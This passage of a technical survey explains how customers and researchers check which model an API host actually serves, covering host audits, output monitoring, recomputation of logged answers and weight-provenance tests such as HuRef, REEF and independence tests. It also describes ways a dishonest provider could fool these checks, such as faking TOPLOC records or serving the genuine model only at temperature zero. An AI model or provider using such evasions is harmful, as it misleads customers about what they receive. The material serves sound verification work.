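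A gap between two hosts doesn't show which of them has changed the model, or whether both have. The distance between GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure was 0.392. Secret substitution seems unlikely in this case, and the two companies may have been serving different versions under one name. Bruckner also lists quantization and caching as possible innocent causes. Some hosts supplied few answers, which makes their distances less reliable.

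Bruckner checked one of these explanations, that the host replays whole stored answers. Many hosts save the calculations for a prompt they have already seen, which reduces the computation needed for the next request without affecting the answer. Replaying a stored answer, however, removes the natural variation between answers. It should also be very fast, so Bruckner looked for sets of identical answers that arrived unusually quickly, and found none that looked like replays.

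### A proprietary name with Qwen's answers

Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the business AI company Writer markets as its own proprietary model, gave answers that closely matched those of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The distance between the two models' answers was 0.141, about the same as between two samples from a single model.

The simplest explanation is that the endpoint served Qwen3-235B or a lightly modified version of it. Writer could have built Palmyra from Qwen's weights, or OpenRouter or its supplier could have linked the Palmyra name to the wrong model. The evidence would be much the same in either case, and Bruckner doesn't accuse anyone of fraud.

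Palmyra's match with Qwen could be a coincidence. Bruckner's 165 models make 13,530 pairs, so a few unrelated pairs may look close by chance. Fingerprints can also suggest the wrong ancestor. NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 49B descends from Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to any Llama's. However, that match, at a distance of 0.303, was much looser than Palmyra's. A longer test or a comparison of the weights could settle how Palmyra and Qwen are related.

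### How Moonshot checks its hosts

Developers of open-weight models have their own reasons to check hosts, because customers who get bad answers may blame the model. Moonshot AI noticed that hosts of its Kimi K2 model differed in their *tool calls*, the structured messages a model writes when it wants other software to do something, such as run a search. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares when it makes tool calls with when Moonshot's own endpoint does. The score is

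F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's endpoint also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made.

Because of sampling, even the official endpoint's answers vary between runs. For the K2-0905 version, the endpoint averaged 84% when scored against its own earlier answers, so Moonshot accepted scores above 80%. In November 2025, Groq (69.52%) and Nebius (50.60%) failed, while the other hosts passed. For K2 Thinking, Chutes (68.10%) and NovitaAI (72.22%) fell below the 73% threshold.

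Moonshot also measured what percentage of tool calls had the correct format. Its own endpoint scored 100% on K2-0905, but four hosts scored between 71.96% and 72.86%. Two popular open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, scored similarly in Moonshot's tests, at 76.00% and 73.13%. A gap in the serving software therefore explains the hosts' scores better than four companies all altering the model by about the same amount.

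vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such gaps. Running the published K2-0905 weights on vLLM at first produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's endpoint. Most of the failures came from the chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. It also inserted stray code when an earlier message was empty, and discarded some valid tool calls because their labels had an unexpected format.

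Fixing the template increased the number of valid calls more than fourfold, without any change to the weights. About a quarter of the calls still failed, often because the model called tools that weren't available. Moonshot's endpoint blocks such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM didn't have. So a host could run exactly the published weights and still fail to match the official service.

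Moonshot has since released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI, in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, traced many odd benchmark scores to incorrect sampling settings. Its own endpoint now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. (Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens, here those that together make up 95% of the probability.)

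The Kimi Vendor Verifier first checks that a host enforces the required settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that the host must explicitly reject a forbidden value, so a timeout doesn't count as a pass. Other tests cover images, tool calls, coding and long mathematical answers. The long answers can expose quantization damage that short answers hide. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

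These checks are good at finding faulty hosting, but a host could enforce the right temperature while running the wrong model. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, and its newsletter, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, promoted its own official endpoint alongside the results.

### Recent results from an independent tester

In August, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an independent alternative, the Endpoint Accuracy Index. The index combines tests of tool use, difficult exam questions and long documents, and compares each host's accuracy with that of the firm's own copy of the model's official weights. A score of 100% means the host matches that copy. In *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which includes data from late October, 11 hosts of Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored between 95% (Databricks) and 101%. Moonshot's own endpoint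 scored 100%.

These scores are much closer together than Moonshot's 2025 results, but the model and tests are different, so the comparison doesn't prove that hosting has improved. A score of 101% may reflect noise or a fault in the reference copy rather than an improvement by the host. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the reference copy typically runs on vLLM, the software that initially mishandled K2.

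The index measures the accuracy customers get, which may be what they care about most. It is much weaker evidence of which weights a host is using. Quantization may hardly affect a benchmark score, as with the 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B, so a host could probably get close to 100% with an undisclosed quantized copy.

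## Output monitoring

An audit covers only the days it ran, so customers may not learn of a later change until the next audit. Output monitoring means repeatedly or continuously observing what an endpoint returns. One form, *change detection*, compares an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, which any customer can do. The other, *recomputation*, runs logged answers through a trusted copy of the claimed weights to check whether the answers are consistent with those weights.

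### How Stability Monitor detects a change

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a change detector called Stability Monitor. It works in five steps:

1. Send the endpoint a fixed set of prompts, several times each, for a total of 800 requests.
2. Convert the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. The vectors for all the prompts make up a fingerprint, and the first fingerprint is the baseline.
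3. Every few hours, take a new fingerprint and measure its distance from the baseline.
4. Shuffle the old and new answers to each prompt many times, as in the permutation tests that auditors use for one-off comparisons, to get a p-value.
5. Combine all the p-values since the baseline. If together they give strong enough evidence of a change, record a change event and make the newest fingerprint the baseline.

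The distance in step 3 is the *energy distance*. Let X and X′ be the vectors for two baseline answers to a prompt, and Y and Y′ the vectors for two new answers. Then

energy distance = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between two vectors and E is the average. Suppose an endpoint used to answer "Yes" every time and now answers "Yes" or "No" equally often, and the vectors for the two words are a distance of 1 apart. The energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. As with the MMD, the terms cancel apart from sampling noise if nothing has changed. Stability Monitor adds up the distances for all the prompts.

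### The problem with testing every day

A test with a 0.05 threshold raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. That may be acceptable for a single audit, but over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

A verifier running 30 tests could divide the 0.05 threshold by 30 and raise an alarm only if a p-value is below about 0.0017. But monitoring often has no planned end date, so the number of tests isn't known in advance, and a small change may never produce such a low p-value in any one test.

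Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence using *e-values*. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is 1/(2√p), which gives 5 when p is 0.01 and 0.5 when p is 1. The verifier can multiply the daily e-values. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Two days with p = 0.01 give a product of 25, enough for an alarm.

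This guarantee requires each p-value to be valid regardless of the earlier results. Stability Monitor compares every fingerprint with the same baseline, so if the baseline happens to be unusual, many later p-values may all be too low. A rule that multiplies the e-values could then raise more false alarms than calculated.

Fewer false alarms also mean slower detection. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, considers this trade-off central to monitoring. With the formula above, the product typically shrinks to about 0.003 over 30 days in which the model doesn't change. If the model then changed and every test gave p = 0.01, the alarm would take six days instead of two. The verifier can avoid this shrinkage by resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls lower, but the guarantee is then weaker and covers only the average wait for a false alarm. With daily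 tests and a threshold of 365, that average is at least a year, and the alarm for the same change takes four days.

### What Stability Monitor found

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves. They took a fingerprint every hour, then changed the model family, the version, the serving software, the numerical precision or the temperature. Every change triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect. There were no false alarms.

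The precision changes included switching a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16-bit to 8-bit, a kind of change that one-off tests often miss. But Leshin and colleagues don't report how many times they tried each change, so it isn't clear how reliably the system would detect an 8-bit copy of another model.

They also monitored commercial hosts of Kimi K2-0905. In November 2025, the system flagged no changes at Moonshot's own endpoint, but it flagged one for nearly every new fingerprint from DeepInfra. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over different machines, which can make a host look permanently unstable even when the model stays the same. In December, the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

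The fingerprints can even identify the host. Over two days in November, Leshin and colleagues compared selected hosts of Kimi K2-0905 and found that each host's fingerprints were more similar to one another than to any other host's. This sensitivity to hosting helps customers who want consistent answers, but it makes an alarm weak evidence that the model was substituted.

### Tracking log-probabilities

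Monitoring is much cheaper if the endpoint returns log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token, with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method averages each token's log-probability over several requests. It then averages the absolute differences between the old and new values and applies a permutation test to the result.

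They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, some of which had received only one step of fine-tuning. Their method gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the equality test by Gao and colleagues. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities and $146 with the equality test. Light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was hard to detect with any of the methods.

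Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. They counted a change only if the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they may have missed smaller ones. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

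Only 23% of the endpoints accessible through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Requests for very short outputs are also easy to block. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own service.

### Finding prompts that sit on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only text. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. At temperature T, one token is e^(Δ/T) times as likely as the other, where Δ is the gap between their logits. Suppose the tokens are tied and a tiny change to the weights opens a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds become 1.01 to 1, a change that would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, they become about 22,000 to 1,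 so one of the two tokens almost never appears.

To find border inputs, the verifier sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose answers differ. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier 23-day experiment, they monitored 53 endpoints that had border inputs, making three requests a day for each of up to five prompts per endpoint, and found eight lasting changes.

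One of these was an actual model replacement. The host Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It announced the redirection in its public changelog, but a customer who hadn't read that would have kept requesting the old model by name and received the new model's answers.

### Version strings

Many services return the model's name or version with each answer, as Anthropic does when Claude Fable 5 falls back to an older model. Recording this metadata takes almost no effort, and a new version string can reveal a change that the provider hasn't announced elsewhere.

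The provider writes the version string, however, so an unchanged string is little evidence that the model is the same. A changed string is stronger evidence that something is different, but the provider may only have renamed the model. Tracking version strings alongside the answers is most useful when only one of them changes. If the answers change but the version string doesn't, the customer can ask the provider why.

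### Anthropic's faults in 2025

The answers can also get worse without anyone deciding to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected Claude in August and September of that year:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made this worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.
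- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- On 25 August, Anthropic also deployed new code for choosing tokens. This triggered a compiler bug that could remove the most likely token from consideration.

Anthropic attributes the problems entirely to infrastructure bugs and says it never reduces quality because of demand. If that is true, a customer who noticed the decline would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic had substituted a cheaper model, even though the service had changed.

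Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers also had limited access to users' conversations for privacy reasons. An outside monitor could also have missed the first fault, because with 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, only about six of Stability Monitor's 800 requests would have been affected.

### What change detection can't show

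An alarm shows that behaviour has changed but doesn't identify the model before or after the change. A lack of alarms doesn't identify the model either, because the host may have served an 8-bit copy since before monitoring began. The baseline would then come from that copy, and the endpoint could look stable. The customer needs a separate test to identify at least the baseline model.

A fixed baseline is also better than a moving one at catching a series of small updates. Stability Monitor keeps its baseline until it raises an alarm, but the log-probability study compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the set before it, which works well only for sudden changes.

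### Recomputing logged answers

Recomputation avoids the baseline problem because it checks answers against the claimed weights. The verifier feeds a logged prompt and answer into a trusted copy of the model. The full text already exists, so the copy can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. At each position, the verifier sees which token the claimed model would have produced.

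Even if a provider runs the model it claims to, its answer may not exactly match the reference answer. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. These small differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 attempts, with random sampling turned off.

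Their main method, Token-DiFR, reduces this problem by scoring each token given the provider's own preceding text, so one flipped token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. It also requires the provider and verifier to use the same random seed. Much serving software samples by adding a random number to each token's logit and choosing the highest total. With a shared seed, both sides add the same random numbers, and any disagreement has to come from the logits or the sampling method. The score for each token is

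gap = (ℓᵥ + Tgᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + Tg꜀)

where v is the token the verifier would have chosen, c is the token the provider returned, ℓ is a logit, g is the random number and T is the temperature. If the tokens are the same, the gap is zero. If the verifier's totals are 12.31 for its own choice and 12.30 for the provider's, rounding could easily explain the disagreement. A gap of 4 would be much more suspicious. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with the averages from honest set-ups.

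In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. The table shows how often an altered set-up scored higher than an honest one for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change | With 300 tokens | With 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 92.2% | 100% |
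| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 55.6% | 76.9% |

Karvonen and colleagues estimate that processing costs a few dollars per million tokens, so 10,000 tokens cost a few cents. The method could also help with faults like Anthropic's. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the model's two most likely candidates. For the Qwen model, averaging all the gaps missed the bug, but counting only the most extreme gaps detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

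### Which differences count as noise

The verifier has to decide how much variation to accept. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same Qwen weights on two serving programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, with vLLM as the reference. The average gap from the reference was 0.06 for the honest Hugging Face version and 0.05 for a vLLM version with 4-bit weights. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main set of honest examples because including them would make real changes harder to detect. A customer could reasonably do the same, but a host using Hugging Face's software might then fail the check despite having the right weights.

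In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that most of this noise isn't random. Repeated runs with the same type of processor, software and settings gave identical results down to the last bit, except with some code for quantized models that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. If a provider disclosed its set-up and recorded how many requests it processed together, a verifier could demand an exact match. The verifier wouldn't need the same hardware, since Cankaya reproduced the rounding of several NVIDIA processors in software. This would make it much harder for a dishonest provider to blame noise, but it requires much more cooperation than most customers can expect.

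### Fingerprints from inside the model

Providers can also record some of the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. It uses large values because rounding affects them less. A compact encoding reduces each record to 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the values and compares them with the record.

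To allow for noise, the comparison checks each number's exponent, which sets its rough size, separately from its mantissa, which gives its digits. An answer passes if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and, where the exponents match, the mantissas are close. Across different processors and software, honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a short hidden prompt that told the model to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125.

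TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing results from the same experiments, so its error rate on new set-ups could be higher. They also found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit computation. Activation-DiFR, a similar method from Karvonen and colleagues, detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. It typically needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

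A provider could get around both methods by writing the answer with a small model, running the finished text through the claimed model once, and submitting the resulting values. The values would match even though the claimed model didn't write the answer. Token-DiFR prevents this by checking the choice of tokens, but it needs the shared seed.

Verifiers can check a sample of answers instead of every one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model with the help of untrusted computers, describes using TOPLOC to check randomly chosen batches up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated them. The computers' owners received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work, without knowing in advance which batches would be checked.

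### Recomputation on commercial endpoints

Most hosts don't share their random seeds, but a verifier doesn't need one if it sets the temperature to zero. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, as its advertised configuration implied. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, as it advertised.

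Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A host running the right weights can therefore fail the check if it gives the model different input from the verifier's.

A dishonest host could also run the genuine model only when the temperature is zero. Checking ordinary traffic requires the weights, shared seeds and the exact sampling procedure. Customers of closed models like Claude don't have the weights, but the developers can use recomputation to check their own services. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes letting customers do this recomputation for proprietary models inside secure hardware. Cryptographic proofs could avoid recomputation but are still very slow.

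When the seed and settings are known, a close match over thousands of tokens is strong evidence that the logged answers came from the claimed weights or something nearly indistinguishable from them. This evidence doesn't cover answers missing from the log. A provider that keeps the log could leave out answers from another model, so customers should save their own copies and choose which ones to check.

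## Structural checks on the weights

Recomputation checks answers against one set of weights. A verifier who has the weights of two models can instead compare them directly to find out whether one model descends from the other or both come from a common ancestor. The main difficulty, which Glukhov raised, is that two files can differ in nearly every number and still represent the same function.

### Swapping two hidden units

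A very small network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs (x₁ and x₂), two hidden units (h₁ and h₂), which hold intermediate values, and one output (y):

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)

y = 4h₁ + 5h₂

If both inputs are 1, the hidden units have values 3 and 2, and the output is 4 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 22. If the hidden units swap places, each keeping its own weights, their values are listed as 2 and 3, and the output is 5 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 22. The two networks give the same output for every input because they add the same two terms in a different order.

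| Stored weights | Original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1, 2, 3, −1 | 3, −1, 1, 2 |
| Output layer | 4, 5 | 5, 4 |

The swap changes the file's hash and moves every number. It also defeats the usual entry-by-entry measure, *cosine similarity*, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists, adds the products and divides by the product of their lengths as vectors. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated large models score close to 0. The two first layers here score (3 − 2 + 3 − 2)/15, or about 0.13.

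A layer in a large language model may have 14,000 hidden units, and there are more than 10^51,000 ways to order them without changing the model's function. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reordered units in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and entry-by-entry similarity clearly fell.

Weights can also be reordered without any intent to hide something. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that converting Llama-type models to GGUF, a popular file format, rearranges some rows of the attention weights. After their software reversed this, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Entry-by-entry comparison is therefore a good first test when nobody has tried to disguise the model, but a low score doesn't rule out copying.

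### Quantities that don't depend on order

One solution is to compare quantities that reordering can't change. In the small network, a verifier can multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output, then add the products for each input. The sum is 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 19 for x₁ and 4 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 3 for x₂. The swapped network has the same sums.

HuRef, a method from 2024, applies this idea to language models. A model's attention layers use two matrices, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K, to decide how much each token should draw on the others. Someone could disguise both by multiplying them by the same rotation R, but their product would stay the same:

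(W_Q R)(W_K R)ᵀ = W_Q R Rᵀ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The rotation disappears because R Rᵀ is the identity matrix. HuRef also multiplies the product on both sides by the embeddings of chosen tokens (the lists of numbers that represent those tokens inside the model). This cancels any reordering of the coordinates that all the layers share. The verifier then computes the cosine similarity between the two models' products.

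A dishonest accuser could choose tokens that make unrelated models look alike. *SELF* (2025) searched for such tokens and found some that made Qwen1.5-7B's HuRef fingerprint very similar to Llama-2-7B's. To be credible, a verifier should fix the tokens before seeing the results or let somebody neutral choose them.

### Comparing internal representations

*REEF* (2024) compares the values two models compute rather than their weights. The verifier gives both models the same statements and records the values in a chosen layer. The verifier then makes a table for each model, showing how similar its values are for every pair of statements, and compares the two tables.

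Reordering hidden units doesn't affect these tables. In the small network, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) produce the hidden values (3, 2) and (1, 3). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9. After the two hidden units are swapped, the hidden values are (2, 3) and (3, 1), which also give 9.

The comparison uses *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let K and L be the two tables, calculated after subtracting each unit's average value. Then

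CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of statements i and j. This is the cosine similarity between the tables. Each table has one row and one column per statement, so the method also works on models with different numbers of hidden units.

*Beyond QA Matching* tested REEF on the same 22 derived models as LLMmap. Using 200 statements, REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 models and in the top three for 21. LLMmap had ranked it first for only five. Access to the models' internal values evidently helps a lot, although REEF sometimes ranked a close relative above the actual parent.

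Unrelated models can also have similar representations. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, found CKA scores above 0.9 between some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which Meta and Alibaba developed separately. Models that learn from similar text may well organise it in similar ways. On LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models, REEF was right 89.2% of the time and HuRef 99.2%.

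### Independence tests

A similarity score doesn't reveal how often chance would produce one as high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate this for the hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. Their basic test resembles the permutation tests that auditors use on answers, but it shuffles hidden units:

1. Measure the similarity between the two models' weights.
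2. Shuffle the first model's hidden units at random, moving each unit's weights together, as in the small network.
3. Measure the similarity between the shuffled copy and the second model, and repeat many times.
4. See where the original similarity ranks among the shuffled ones. If it beats all of 99 shuffled copies, the p-value is 1/100.

The test works because the order of hidden units within a layer is arbitrary: developers normally initialise the weights at random in a way that treats all the units in a layer alike, and so do the usual training algorithms. If the two models are independent, the first model's units should match the second's no better in their original order than in any other. If one model came from the other, each unit still resembles the unit in the same position in the other model, and shuffling the units destroys this match.

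Getting a p-value of one in a billion this way would take about a billion shuffles. A faster version matches units one-to-one between the two models by similarity and checks whether the matched units come in the same order. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

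These tests will probably miss a copied model if a thief shuffles its hidden units, though their false-positive rate stays correct. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test that lines up the two models' hidden units before comparing them. Its results aren't guaranteed to be exact p-values, but for 141 independent pairs they were spread about as evenly between 0 and 1 as real p-values would be. For every related pair, they were almost zero. The test also detected copies disguised in ways that defeat HuRef.

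Zhang and Goldstein get p-values from the embeddings alone. Their method finds the rotation U that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's, then finds the reordering P of the coordinates that is closest to U. The score, c, is the trace of PUᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries). It equals n, the number of coordinates, if one set of embeddings is just a reordering of the other. Their approximate upper bound on the p-value is

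p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

where n! allows for the search through every possible reordering. With 896 coordinates, c has to exceed about 102 before the bound falls below 1. Qwen2.5-0.5B and a copy retrained with a new tokenizer scored 326, for a p-value of about 10^−20,806.

That number shouldn't be taken literally because it assumes that the rotation between unrelated models is completely random, which Zhang and Goldstein prove only when one model's embeddings are still at their random starting values. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, may not preserve this randomness. But the gap between related and unrelated models was so wide that almost any threshold gave the same results, and the method classified every LeaFBench case correctly.

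Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent even if they learned from the same data or one was distilled from the other. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random seeds and two bodies of text. Models with the same seed matched even when they had learned from different text, and models with different seeds didn't match even when the text was the same. These tests therefore detect shared starting weights. Cisco's definition of descent differs slightly because it includes formal distillation and excludes separate training runs from the same seed.

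### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco has combined several measures in a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, that runs on an ordinary processor. It starts with the metadata, comparing the two models' configurations before loading any weights. If that doesn't settle the matter, it computes five signals from the weights:

- *Embedding Anchor Similarity* compares how the token embeddings are positioned relative to one another.
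- *Embedding Norm Distribution* compares the embeddings' lengths, which partly reflect how common each token was in the training text.
- *Norm Layer Fingerprint* compares the small normalisation layers, which change little during fine-tuning.
- *Layer Energy Profile* compares how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer.
- *Weight-Value Cosine* compares a sample of the weights entry by entry. Independent models score about zero.

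Swapping two hidden units, as in the small network, should disturb only the last of these signals, because the others don't depend on the units' order. The kit combines the signals into a score from 0 to 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a link. If it can't compute a signal, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the rest. It also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score, since independent models such as StableLM and Pythia can share a tokenizer.

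Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision (the share of reported links that were real) and 94.6% recall (the share of real links that the kit found). These figures imply three missed links and one false one. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes of architecture, such as distilling a 12-layer model into four layers. Such changes could well explain the missed links, but they don't explain the false one.

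The metadata stage deserves some caution. Cisco writes that the kit can confidently classify two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. But it warns that a configuration file can't show whether somebody copied the weights, and under its own definition a shared architecture isn't enough to make two models related. The kit correctly separated Open LLaMA from Llama 2, so it evidently doesn't treat every shared design as conclusive. In a dispute, it would still be sensible to compare the weights, whatever the metadata shows.

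### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a *mixture of experts*, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Developers can make such a model by copying layers from an ordinary one and training the result further, a process called upcycling.

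The accusation rested on a very simple measure, which Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, describe. For each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of all the numbers in the query matrix, which shows how widely the numbers spread around their average. This gave one value per layer, or a curve running through the depth of the model. They did the same for the key, value and output matrices, the other main parts of an attention layer, and measured how closely Pangu's curves followed Qwen's:

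| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most correlations among the twelve models were between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves stayed similar between known relatives, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model and the smaller model Alibaba had upcycled it from.

zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, reported another piece of evidence: Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

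Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also acknowledged drawing on other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That would explain the copyright line without any reuse of weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained.

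The main technical objection is that unrelated models may also have similar curves. A standard deviation ignores the order of the numbers in a matrix, so reordering them can't disguise a copy, but it also discards nearly all other information about the matrix. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so each of its curves has only 48 points, and models trained in similar ways might develop similar curves. Yoon and colleagues themselves found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family. Cisco's definition doesn't count a different-sized model in the same family as a descendant, so a correlation near 0.9 may arise without copying.

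Yoon and colleagues also calculated p-values for their correlations, but these don't resolve the objection. The usual p-value for a correlation tests whether two curves have no relationship, and the curves of unrelated models already tend to rise and fall together. Resolving the objection requires knowing how often two independently trained models reach a correlation of 0.927, and twelve models are too few to estimate that.

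Later work gives the measure some support. It was right 99.6% of the time in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison on LeaFBench. Bin Adil and Aamir combined it with three other measures and tested the result on 13 models with documented parents. Their tool identified the right parent every time and raised no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairings. They concluded from the Pangu dispute that a similarity score is unconvincing without the scores of unrelated models for comparison, so their tool always prints both. The strongest conclusion it reports is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model.

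That wording would have suited the Pangu case. The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but it didn't justify HonestAGI's further claims about fabrication and misconduct. Huawei had published the weights, so an entry-by-entry comparison or an independence test could have provided much better evidence. Zhang and Goldstein later included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models and still listed its origin as unclear.

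### The ellipse signature

All the methods so far require access to the model's weights or internal values. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a structural trait that a verifier can read from log-probabilities.

Just before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it normalises its vector of internal values to a fixed length, so every such vector lies on the surface of a sphere. The last layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, whose shape depends on that layer's weights.

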